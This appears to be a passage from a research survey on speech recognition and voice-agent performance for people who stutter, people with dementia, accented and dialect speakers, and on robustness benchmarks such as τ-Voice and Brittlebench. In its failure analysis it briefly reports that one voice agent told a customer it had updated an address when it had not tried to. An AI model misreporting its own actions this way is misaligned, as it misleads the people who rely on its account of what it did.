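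For *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), who work at Apple and could test the company's own recogniser, surveyed 61 people who stutter. Of these, 25 said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. Among the 57 who had ever been cut off, 44 blamed a pause or a block (when a speaker tries to talk but no sound comes out). One respondent said that being cut off made them feel rushed, which worsened the stutter. If this is common, an endpointer that cuts speakers off too early adds to the stuttering that it handles badly.

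Lea and colleagues also analysed recordings from 91 people who stutter, who had made up their own commands for tasks such as finding song lyrics. Apple had set the endpointer's threshold so that it cut off 3% of utterances from the general population. It cut off 23.8% of utterances from 41 speakers with moderate or severe stutters, and more than half of the utterances from seven of them. To reduce these errors, the researchers raised the threshold, choosing three new settings based on recordings from the other 50 speakers. The table shows the results for the 41.

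| Threshold chosen for | Utterances cut off | Median wait after speaking | Wait exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The first increase in the threshold is the most worthwhile, removing about four-fifths of the cut-offs and adding 1.2 seconds to the typical wait. The last increase adds almost another second and prevents fewer than 2 cut-offs per 100 utterances. Because speakers also have to wait after fluent commands, a setting that each user can choose makes more sense than a higher threshold for everyone.

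Speakers can avoid the trade-off by using a button to mark when they have finished. Some phones let people hold a button while they speak, and all 27 survey respondents who had a device with this feature found it useful. Dictation software usually has people click to start and click to stop, and far fewer respondents complained that it cut them off. People who type to a language model press "send" when they finish, so being cut off has no direct counterpart in typed text.

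### How a stutter becomes extra words

Transcripts of the same recordings also had more errors when the speaker's stutter was more severe. The average word error rate for speakers with mild stutters (at most 5% of words disfluent) was 4.8%, about the same as for the general public. It was 13.6% for moderate stutters and 49.2% for severe ones.

Among the 41 speakers with moderate or severe stutters, 80.9% of the errors were insertions, 17.5% were substitutions and 1.6% were deletions. Lea and colleagues count errors against what the speaker meant to say, so an exact transcript of "I I I want" would contain two insertions. This standard is reasonable for dictation, since several survey respondents complained that their repetitions and fillers appeared in their text messages.

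Most of the insertions, however, were probably not faithful copies of this kind. Only 5.5% of the utterances contained a repeated whole word, whereas 58.6% contained a repeated part of a word, as in "be- be- become". A recogniser tends to output whole words, so it turns each "be-" into the word "be", which the speaker never intended. In one example, "vocabulary" spoken with repetitions came out as "vocab cab Cavaleri". Across speakers, the rank correlation between word error rate and part-word repetitions was 0.85. For blocks it was 0.21, which was not statistically significant, but blocks had the strongest correlation with cut-offs (0.64), so a speaker who blocks silently tends to lose the end of a sentence.

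The first of Apple's two fixes for the transcripts changed how the recogniser chooses between candidate sentences. In simplified form, it picks the words with the highest value of

match to the sound + a × plausibility of the word sequence − b × number of words

Lea and colleagues increased a and b. A stray "be" usually matches the sound only loosely and makes an unlikely command, so a sentence without it now scores higher. The changes cut the average word error rate for the 41 speakers from 25.4% to 12.4%. Among utterances with part-word repetitions, 43% improved and 4% got worse. A larger a also makes the recogniser more likely to replace unusual sentences with common ones. That suits short commands but would be riskier in free dictation, where people say unlikely things.

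The second fix edits the finished transcript. It deletes "oh", which is how the recogniser often transcribes a filler, unless the speaker means zero. It also deletes a repeated word or phrase when a simple language model gives the repetition a low probability, so it can keep both words in "we had had many discussions". Alone, this fix lowered the error rate from 25.4% to 18.1%. Both fixes together lowered it to 9.9%.

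The word error rate overstated the practical harm for voice commands. Speakers with severe stutters had a word error rate of 49.2%, but the assistant chose the wrong action for only 18.4% of their commands, because the component that interprets the transcript could often recover the meaning. Dictation has no such component, so people dictating a message see every error. The two fixes reduced wrong actions among the 41 speakers from 10.4% to 5.4%.

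General progress in speech recognition also helps people who stutter. Lea and colleagues ran all 91 speakers' recordings through archived versions of Apple's recogniser, and the error rate fell from 29.5% with the 2017 version to 19.9% with the 2022 version. The targeted fixes, which used recordings from only 50 people, reduced errors by a larger proportion on the harder subset of speakers.

### Speakers with dementia

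In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) used two of the smaller versions of Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, to transcribe recordings of 83 older adults reading a fixed list of commands to Amazon's Alexa. The average word error rate was about 32% for people with dementia, 14% for those with mild impairment and 12% for those with no impairment. The difference between the mild and unimpaired groups was not statistically significant. The larger of the two models made fewer errors for everyone and narrowed the gap between groups.

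Everyone read the same commands, so differences in vocabulary or grammar can't explain the result. The speakers with dementia were slower and quieter, and their loudness was less steady. Quiet, unsteady speech went with more errors across the whole sample. Surprisingly, having fewer pauses also went with more errors, and the speakers with dementia paused less than the others. One sentence in the paper's discussion gives the opposite relation, but the statistical results are clear. Fewer pauses may go with more errors because the speakers with dementia left a weaker gap between "Alexa" and the command, which Cohn and colleagues suggest as a topic for further research.

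This finding doesn't mean that pausing is safe in ordinary use, because the analysis kept only recordings that matched the intended command, which would exclude any that an endpointer had cut short. It also excluded two people with dementia who had so much trouble with the wake word that few of their commands were recorded correctly. Participants also read aloud, so they didn't have to search for words, and the gap could well be larger in spontaneous speech.

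The gap was widest for commands that control devices, such as "Alexa, turn the bedroom light on". This may be partly because the category includes some of the shortest commands on the list, and one wrong word in a short command produces a high error rate. In "Alexa, play jazz", it is 33%.

### Transcripts of things nobody said

Recognisers sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text that has no basis in the recording. Tay and colleagues designed the WildASR benchmark partly to measure this. They tested seven recognisers, including Gemini 3 Pro and Whisper Large V3, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The tests vary the sound conditions, the speaker (children, older adults and people with accents) and the form of the utterance (very short, cut off partway, or mixing two languages).

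The most damaging sound condition resembles a pause in a noisy room. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. This raised the average error rate by 2.5 points on English sentences read aloud and by 67.7 points, to 87.6%, on English conversation. The error rates for Japanese and Korean conversation, which count characters instead of words, rose to about 140%.

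An error rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain more wrong words than the speaker said. In one recording the speaker said only "Yeah", and the transcript was a 16-word apology for being unable to listen to audio files. That counts as one substitution and 15 insertions for one spoken word, an error rate of 1,600%. Another recording stopped after "so Putin took the", and the recogniser completed the sentence with an invented account of Putin's thinking about the West.

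The design of many recent recognisers helps explain these errors. They predict each word partly from the sound and partly from the words before it, much as a text model does. When a clip is short or noisy, the sound provides little evidence, so the recogniser relies more on which words usually come next. Tay and colleagues add that developers often remove very short clips from the training data, which leaves the recogniser few examples to learn from.

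On English utterances of fewer than six words, the seven recognisers had word error rates of 39% to 74%. Tay and colleagues also report a hallucination error rate, which measures errors of meaning and ranged from 21% to 39%. Gemini 3 Pro made the most word errors on these clips but ranked in the middle for hallucination. The hallucination rate matters more for a voice agent that acts on requests, because one wrong word can reverse the meaning, as when "no I can" is transcribed as "no I can't".

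Some errors on short utterances come from assigning correctly transcribed words to the wrong speaker, not from inventing words. *Decoding disparities*, a study of conversations between nurses and patients at home, found that this was the main reason Amazon's general recogniser had an error rate of 86% on utterances under five words, compared with 37% on those over eleven.

Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on the WildASR recordings, so the audio still contained most of the information.

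For recognisers that accept written instructions, the wording of those instructions is another source of variation. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded requests for the same plain transcript. The standard deviation of the error rate across the ten wordings was 46 points on recordings of Chinese children, but at most 0.6 points on the English recordings of children, older adults and accented speakers.

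### Dialect, accent and the promise of larger models

The best-known result on dialect comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The study matched 2,141 clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Transcripts had more than half their words wrong for 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

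Error rates for Black speakers varied by location, possibly because of dialect. The median was 38% in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina, and 31% in Washington, DC. In Rochester, New York, it was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. The Rochester speakers used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English, the dialect that many Black Americans speak to varying degrees. Clips with more of these features tended to have more errors.

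Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out whether the vocabulary, grammar or pronunciation of a dialect caused the recognisers to make more errors with Black speakers. Vocabulary could not explain the gap, because 98% to 99% of the words each group used appeared somewhere in the recognisers' output. The language models inside the recognisers were hidden, so the researchers examined three others as substitutes and found that the Black speakers' words were slightly easier to predict on average. The gap was just as large on short phrases that speakers from both groups happened to say. That leaves pronunciation, and suggests that much of this failure would disappear if the same people typed.

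Dialect grammar did cause some difficulty, though. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had a perplexity of 305 on "he a pastor" and 67 on "he's a pastor", so the dialect form was much harder for it to predict. Black speakers in the sample used fewer distinct words, which probably hid this effect in the averages. A model that processes only text can therefore still assign dialect grammar a lower probability. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the model's answers are also worse.

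These recognisers are now old, and many developers expected larger training sets to close the gaps. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and, as Rai and colleagues report, said in 2022 that Whisper was more robust to accents and technical language. This was true compared with earlier open recognisers. On the Indian lectures, even a small version of Whisper had a median error rate of 11.8%, against 28.6% for Wav2Vec 2.0 and 96.4% for DeepSpeech.

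In later tests, the improvement was uneven. Whisper was more accurate than YouTube's captions for both men and women on those lectures, but the gap between the sexes was 2.3 points for Whisper and 0.9 for YouTube. *Decoding disparities* reported a median error rate of 84% for Whisper on talk between patients and nurses, compared with 39% for Amazon. Tay and colleagues measured error rates for Whisper Large V3 of 4.1% on accented English and 51.0% on regional accents of Mandarin.

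Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether accent gaps were closing by themselves. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, including several versions of Whisper, on eight sets of English recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. A statistical test on just 16 systems can miss a moderate decline, so the gap may have narrowed in other sets too. But progress was not steady, and error rates for some minority accents rose by as much as 65 points from one generation to the next.

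Metzger and colleagues blame the benchmarks. Of the 61 English evaluations that developers of these systems reported, only 12 addressed a range of accents at all. Developers would notice before release if a new model got worse on American English, but they might miss the same decline on Vietnamese-accented English.

### Small gaps and tangled causes

Recognisers transcribe some groups of speakers about as accurately as others. In Voice of India, error rates for men were only 3.1% to 4.3% higher than for women, and differences between income groups were minor. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which tested systems that transcribe individual sounds, found similar error rates for men and women in three collections of recordings. In WildASR, all seven recognisers had error rates below 3% for older English speakers and below 7% for accented ones.

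The low figure for accents and the gaps of 9 to 26 points in *Connecting the Dots* measure different things. Metzger and colleagues select the worst accent in each set and average over systems of very different quality. WildASR pools many accents, so its figure is a poor guide to how well recognisers handle the hardest one. About a quarter of its English recordings come from Canadians and Australians, whose speech is well represented in training data.

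The same problem affects the encouraging results from India. Differences by age, gender and income were small, but speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India, had error rates of 55% to 65% if they lived in Tamil Nadu, far to the south. Comparing speakers by one trait at a time can't reveal a failure that depends on a combination of traits. WildASR's good results for English-speaking adults don't extend to children, for whom the lowest error rate was 18.2%. Testing with synthetic voices would have hidden this failure, because Whisper's error rate was 21.7% on real children and 3.7% on computer-generated child speech with the same words.

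It is harder to tell from natural recordings why a recogniser fails, because speed, accent, noise and subject vary together. The 2020 comparison of Black and white speakers drew on two separate interview projects. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) matched speakers in a similar way, but warns that recording quality and transcription habits may have contributed to the gap it measured.

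Adjusting for noise can widen the gap in error rates between groups of speakers. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) estimated the noise in each recording and removed the part of the error rate that noise could predict. The differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 model versions tested and grew by 15% on average. Poor microphones are therefore an unlikely explanation for those differences, although the noise estimate does not capture echo or distortion.

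Researchers have no comparable way to isolate hesitation. They can add noise to a finished recording, as Tay and colleagues did, or have everyone read the same sentence, as in the dementia study. But people reading from a script rarely search for a word or change their minds, and those who do so in conversation also differ in their choice of words, their speed and how much they have left to say.

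## Experiments with simulated callers: accents, pauses and interruptions

A simulated caller is a program that speaks to a voice system in a synthetic voice and pursues a goal, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle. Researchers can repeat the same call and change only one thing, like the caller's accent or whether the caller interrupts, which they can't do with natural recordings. But a system may respond differently to a synthetic caller than to a person.

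### How a simulated caller works

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) describe one such caller in detail in *τ-Voice*. Most of them work at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. They divide each call into 200-millisecond steps. The caller and the agent exchange audio in every step, so both can talk at once.

The language model GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words from a description of the task and instructions to talk as people do on the phone. A speech synthesiser then reads them aloud as one of seven personas, each with its own voice and speaking style. The program adds background noise such as traffic or a barking dog, compresses the sound as a telephone network would, and cuts out short fragments of it.

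Separate rules control when the caller speaks. The caller waits for one second of silence before replying. While the agent is speaking, a language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt or give a backchannel, a brief sign of attention such as "mm-hmm". If the agent interrupts, the caller keeps talking for a second and then stops.

The voice services from OpenAI, Google and xAI measure time by the audio they receive, not by a clock, so the simulation can pause while GPT-4.1 generates a reply without sending the agent extra silence. A fixed random seed places the noise and the lost fragments at the same points in every run. The runs are still not perfectly controlled, because the language models can produce different words each time.

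### Accents, noise and turn-taking in τ-Voice

τ-Voice takes 278 customer-service tasks from an earlier text benchmark: 114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecoms. After each call, a program compares the company's mock database with the correct final state, and a language model checks that the agent gave the customer the right information. An agent that chats pleasantly but saves the wrong address fails the task.

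GPT-5, reasoning at length and working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents from xAI, OpenAI and Google completed 51%, 49% and 31% on clean audio (American accents, no background noise or interruptions), and 38%, 35% and 26% on realistic audio (varied accents, noise and interruptions).

Most of the gap between text and voice is thus already present on clean audio. Much of the gap could come from weaker reasoning, although the plain-language summary of *τ-Voice* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, attributes it largely to voice itself. The voice agents are different models from GPT-5, and they have to reply almost immediately. Even in text, GPT-4.1, which answers without extended reasoning, completed only 54% of the tasks. In telecoms it managed 34%, well below the 58% that xAI's voice agent achieved on clean audio. To separate the two causes, Ray and colleagues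 propose that future work run the same text model with and without a speech recogniser in front of it.

For the retail tasks, they added each group of difficulties to the clean calls separately. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
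| With turn-taking difficulties | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% |

The turn-taking difficulties include interruptions, backchannels, coughs and remarks to someone else in the room, such as "hold on". On average, accents lowered the three agents' scores by 10 points, turn-taking difficulties by 7 and noise by 4. That ranking depends heavily on xAI's agent, which lost 18 points to accents. Google's and OpenAI's agents lost more points to turn-taking difficulties than to accents.

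With only 114 tasks, chance can easily move one of these percentages by 5 points, so the effects of noise and xAI's apparent gain from turn-taking difficulties may not be real. The xAI agent also did better with all three difficulties than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly compensated for the accents, but chance is a simpler explanation, since it is hard to see how street noise would make an accent easier to follow.

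They also measured how the agents behaved during realistic calls. xAI's agent interrupted the caller 84 times per 100 turns, Google's 21 times and OpenAI's 14 times. (One sentence in the paper gives Google the lowest rate, but the table gives it to OpenAI.) OpenAI's agent always responded when it should have, but it correctly ignored coughs, backchannels and remarks to other people only 6% of the time, compared with 54% for Google's and 57% for xAI's. But Google's agent often failed to reply to the caller or to stop when interrupted. Apple's endpointer had a similar tradeoff between reacting too readily and too slowly.

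Two raters examined 91 failed calls to find out what went wrong. The calls came from tasks that text models could complete but most voice agents could not, and from tasks that most voice agents could complete only on clean audio. In the first group, faulty reasoning by the agent caused 13 of the 43 failures and faulty transcription caused 10. In the second group, each caused 16 of the 48 failures. Many agents could not verify the customer's identity because they misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out. One agent told a customer that it had updated an address when it had not tried to.

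The simulated caller caused 14 of the 91 failures, mostly through reasoning errors. τ-Voice therefore probably understates somewhat how well the agents would do with callers who know what they want, although the raters looked only at selected tasks.

### Later results on the same tasks

Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a company post from May 2026, reports that the best score by a voice agent on realistic audio rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Sierra describes the last step as a gain of 29 points, which puts the previous best at 38%, the highest realistic-audio score in the original paper. xAI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026), the announcement of the model that reached 67%, also describes the leaderboard as a test with noise, accents and interruptions. The 67% should therefore be compared with 38%, not with the 51% that the best agent achieved on clean audio.

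Sierra credits most of the jump to reasoning, which xAI's model does in the background while the conversation continues. This fits the earlier evidence that hearing was only part of the problem. Later results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also suggest that reasoning helps. In its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, Gemini 3.8 Live completes 30.1% of the τ-Voice tasks, and the version with extended thinking completes 68.6%.

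The highest scores on that leaderboard are 79.9% for Phonic 1, 74.5% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 and 71.6% for Grok Voice 3.0. These scores aren't directly comparable with Sierra's. Grok Voice 1.0 scores 52.1% on the leaderboard, but what appears to be the same model scored 67% in Sierra's test. The leaderboard now uses a second version of the benchmark, τ-Voice 2.0, which may explain the difference. Progress is still large on the leaderboard's own scale, where OpenAI's voice model from August 2025 scores 30.4%.

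GPT-Live-1 was also tested under different conditions from the other models. According to the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the simulated caller generated its speech in real time for GPT-Live-1, which also received extra instructions to pass reasoning and actions to a separate model. The other models had the standard caller and only the shared instructions. GPT-Live-1's 3-point lead over Grok Voice 3.0 could easily come from these differences.

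These results cover whole calls and don't show whether accents still reduce the newest agents' performance more than interruptions do. The retail comparison, which tested one difficulty at a time, included only the older models.

### Hesitations, repetitions and changes of mind

τ-Voice's caller says "um" in both clean and realistic calls, so the comparison between them says nothing about disfluency. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *VOCALBENCH-DF*, varied it directly. They took 2,300 factual questions, edited them to imitate several kinds of disfluent speech, and had a synthesiser read them to 22 speech models. For pauses, they inserted silence into the sound. They also added noise, music or other voices to some recordings.

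They report each result relative to the model's accuracy on fluent questions. A model that answers 60% of fluent questions correctly and 48% of disfluent ones scores 0.80. The table shows the average score for the 22 models, the score for one of them, GPT-4o-audio, and the score for a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o.

| Change to the question | Average of 22 models | GPT-4o-audio | Whisper and GPT-4o |
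|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words or sounds | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Fillers | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Pauses | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| A different question first, then a correction | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Irrelevant talk before the question | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Irrelevant talk after the question | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| White noise | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Repetition did the most consistent harm, almost all of it from repeated sounds inside words, as in "ca-ca-capital". The average score fell to 0.65 when the repetition could occur anywhere in the word, but was 0.95 when whole words were repeated. The cascade showed the same difference, scoring 0.58 with repeated sounds and 0.98 with repeated words at the most severe of three levels.

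That contrast helps show which speech failures carry over to text. GPT-4o had little trouble reading a transcript with extra words, but it could not recover words that Whisper had transcribed as other words. The Apple study of people who stutter found the same kind of recognition error in human speech.

When irrelevant talk came before the question, models averaged 0.48, but some scored around 0.9 or higher and most of the others scored below 0.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weaker models fix on the false start and fail to reconcile it with the final question. There may also be a technical cause, since many of the weaker models use the sound-processing component of Whisper, which processes sound in 30-second windows. At the middle level of severity, the recordings with irrelevant talk first lasted about 45 seconds, so a model that received only the first window would never reach the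 question. Most of the same models did well when the question came first.

The paper also compares the models' overall average of 0.82 with a human score of 0.97. The two scores measure different things, because the human raters judged whether they could understand the recordings and did not answer the questions.

### When the caller expects the agent to act

Misunderstanding a correction matters more when an agent books something. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested requests such as one for a flight to New York that the speaker changes to Boston mid-sentence. Instead of a synthetic voice, it used 100 recordings of 12 people, made mostly with built-in microphones. The speakers acted out a scenario in their own words. Unlike a simulated caller, a recording can't react to the agent, but its hesitations come from a human speaker.

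The six systems had to call the right functions, such as a flight search, with exactly the right details. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime completed 60% of the tasks, Gemini Live 3.1 completed 54% and a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o completed 45%. The other three systems completed between 41% and 49%. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest, answering in about 4 seconds, but it gave no reply in 22 scenarios. The cascade always replied but took about 10 seconds.

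The cascade did worst on self-corrections, completing only 18% of those tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-Realtime. These percentages imply 17 recordings, with 3 successes for the cascade and 10 for GPT-Realtime. Samples this small can't reliably show the exact order of difficulty among disfluencies. GPT-Realtime found pauses slightly harder than self-corrections (56%), and the open model Ultravox did worst on false starts (25%).

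The cascade's 18% is surprising, because Whisper and GPT-4o scored 0.99 on corrected questions in VocalBench-DF. GPT-4o can evidently understand a correction when it has the whole transcript. But in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 the audio arrives live, and the cascade started speaking before the person had finished in 33% of turns. It may sometimes have acted on "New York" before the person corrected it to "Boston". The tasks also require exact function calls, so timing is probably not the whole explanation.

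A model that acts before the speaker finishes does not necessarily interrupt. Grok made its first function call before the speaker had finished in 41.6% of cases but interrupted in only 25.5%. Ultravox made early function calls in 23.2% of cases but interrupted in 47.9%, often to say something like "Let me check on that".

An interruption does less harm if the system keeps listening. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system in which one component handles the conversation and another carries out the actions. When the caller pauses, the conversational component often says a short phrase such as "Okay, I am here", which counts as an interruption. But it keeps listening, so the other component usually still receives the complete request before acting.

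### When an accent changes the answer

Accents can also change an audio-native model's answer without making the task fail. *VIBE* (2026) uses recordings of human speakers to measure how far models' open-ended answers shift with the speaker's accent. On a collection of 24 speakers, the shift was largest when people asked for advice (average score 8.25) and smallest when the model reviewed job candidates (1.97). Models ranked similarly by accent bias on a second collection with different accents and sentences (rank correlation 0.76), which makes it less likely that a few unusual voices produced the result.

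The effect on the quality of answers looks smaller and depends on the model. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used a language model to judge the answers, with 18 human participants as a check. LFM2-Audio's helpfulness rating was 0.59 points higher for southern British speakers than for eastern European ones, while the spread across accents for Qwen3-Omni was only 0.14 points. When the judge had to pick the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. Of the direct comparisons of how respectful two answers were, 88% ended in a tie.

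A text model that receives an accurate transcript can't react to an accent in this way. Word error rate doesn't measure this problem, because a model could transcribe every word correctly and still give one speaker worse advice.

### How realistic are the callers?

In *Prompts versus Rules* (October 2026), Wang, Khasanova and colleagues tested whether simulated callers behave as their designers intend. They gave τ-Voice's instructions to three language models and counted the fillers in 299 replies from each. The models produced about 12 to 13 fillers per 1,000 words, or 1.3% at most. This is less than the 1.5% that Hu and colleagues used to imitate prepared speech and far below the 5% they used for casual talk.

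τ-Voice's instructions ask for "um" and "uh" in one place and tell the model to avoid filler words in another. Removing the second instruction made little difference, so the contradiction was not the main cause. The fillers also clustered in one position. With GPT-4o mini, 72% of them were the first word of a turn, after which the caller spoke fluently. When Wang and colleagues wrote their own instructions asking for false starts, the models still produced no longer restarts, the kind of disfluency most likely to change what an agent should do.

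In 20 successful retail calls, τ-Voice's simulated caller interrupted 219 times in 346 agent turns, or about 11 times per call, but gave only 13 backchannels, such as "mm-hmm". The turn-taking condition therefore mostly shows how agents cope with an impatient caller. A caller who interrupted less and backchanneled more might cause fewer or different failures.

Wang and colleagues propose inserting fillers and repetitions by rule, which gives much finer control over their number and position. They work at Dialpad, which has its own simulator. They did not compare either method with human conversations or test whether the agents' scores changed. The audit shows that τ-Voice's caller speaks more fluently and interrupts more than its settings suggest, but not how far this distorts the results.

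Ray and colleagues call their accent results indicative rather than definitive because a synthesiser produced every voice. Each persona also has its own speaking style, so the accent condition changes more than pronunciation. Synthetic accents may be easier to understand than human ones, as synthetic child speech was for Whisper. In that case, the 18-point loss for xAI would be an underestimate.

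Some evidence suggests that synthesisers are biased towards American speech. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners rated human recordings as equally natural whether or not they shared the speaker's accent. When the researchers included synthetic speech, listeners rated voices with their own accent as more natural. Most of the listeners were American, and the paper suggests that synthesisers trained mainly on American English produce speech that matches what Americans expect.

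Listening tests can't easily settle whether a synthetic accent is realistic, because people confuse an unfamiliar accent with unnatural speech. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), raters consistently scored Japanese-accented English lower than American English. Asking them to judge how human the voice sounded reduced the effect, but native English speakers still marked strong accents down more than Japanese raters did. A more direct test would compare how well the agents handle the synthetic caller and recordings of the same lines by people with the same accent.

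For Scale AI's *Audio MultiChallenge*, 47 people held spontaneous conversations with a model. They used strategies that had already made models fail and kept going until they found an error. The 452 resulting conversations contain genuine restarts and corrections, but because the participants were looking for errors, the conversations can't be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

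Artificial Analysis also has people complete scenarios, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unnamed voice models. Across the 22 models on its leaderboard with both scores, the rank correlation between success with human callers and success on τ-Voice is only about 0.44. Gemini 3.8 Live without extended thinking succeeded with human callers 93.2% of the time but completed 30.1% of the τ-Voice tasks. Booking an appointment is probably much easier than many of the τ-Voice tasks, though, so the weak correlation may reflect differences between the tasks more than differences between human and simulated callers.

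## Experiments that edit benchmark questions: typos, spacing and rewording

Researchers have much more control when they edit the text of a benchmark question than when they simulate a call, because the problem and its answer stay the same. Most studies report how far the average score falls when they change the spelling, spacing or wording. Some also measure brittleness, the tendency of a model's answers to switch between right and wrong after edits that keep the question's meaning. Brittleness can be high even when the average score does not change.

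### What four kinds of edit cost

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench covers an unusually wide range of edits. Romanou and colleagues applied them to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and tested two commercial and six open models. The table shows how many percentage points five of the models dropped under the most harmful edit of each kind.

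| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes: typos, missing small words, split or merged words, stray spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding: quotation marks, spaces or new lines before and after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Additions: a persona, an emotional appeal, an explanatory rewording | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
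| Rewording by GPT-4o: new words, new sentence structure, or both | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 compare 2,400 original questions with versions that contained typos, lacked small words, or had merged or split words, to check that the questions kept their meaning. The edit had damaged something needed for the answer in only five cases, usually a phrase the logic depended on, such as "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time.

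The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from the weakest model and an edit that few users would make. With five quotation marks around each question, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%. That is no better than guessing, so the model may often have failed to answer in the required format. When the prompt also included worked examples, accuracy was 10.7%, which is well below guessing and hard to explain without such formatting failures.

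Word changes are closer to how people type, and they lowered every model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos, 4.6 to missing small words and 6.5 to strings of spaces inserted at random places. GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points to typos and between 3.5 and 5.7 points to each of ten other edits. One of those ten was extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points. It is odd that such different edits lowered GPT-5's score by similar amounts, and some other difference between the runs may have contributed.

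Splitting words lowered scores on multiple-choice questions only slightly, by 1.9 points for Claude and 0.5 for Qwen3 32B, whereas speech recognisers do much worse with fragments of words. Split words can do far more harm when a language model has to write code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken spacing into its programs, writing names such as "numbe r", so they could not run even when the logic was right.

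Typos, missing small words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 2.79 points without written reasoning and 2.38 points with it, so reasoning protected only slightly against these edits. The edits also made the reasoning slightly worse, according to GPT-5's ratings, and poorer reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers.

Both of these losses are smaller than the 4 to 6 points Claude lost with the same edits in the main test. This analysis left out questions where the scoring program could not find an answer in the output. It also probably gave more weight to MMLU, the largest benchmark, where typos lowered Claude's score by only about 2 points.

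### Typing errors that people would make

Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of containing a typo, whereas about one in eight of the programmers' prompts in *PromptSet* contained any typos. Romanou and colleagues found that performance drops further as typos become more frequent, so their main results probably overstate the harm from ordinary typing.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the number and kind of errors. Its program, MulTypo, replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It follows the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages, picks long words more often and leaves numbers unchanged. People judged an average of 10 out of 15 of its English sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 when the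 errors ignored the keyboard layout. Arabic was the only language where MulTypo's errors did not look more natural.

The kind of typo greatly affects the score. Zhao and colleagues gave school arithmetic problems in several languages to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. With errors in 40% of the words, the model scored 42.7% when the errors followed the keyboard layout and 26.0% when they did not. With errors in 70% of the words, the scores were 38.8% and 12.0%. Models have probably seen many ordinary typos in their training data, so a test that uses random letters will make them look worse at handling ordinary typos than they are.

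Across 18 open models, errors in one word out of ten lowered scores only slightly when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered arithmetic scores more. Averaged over all the tasks, the smallest instruction-tuned models lost 6% to 10% of their score and the largest lost 4% to 6% (relative changes, not percentage points). Instruction tuning and worked examples in the prompt generally raised scores but did not make models more robust.

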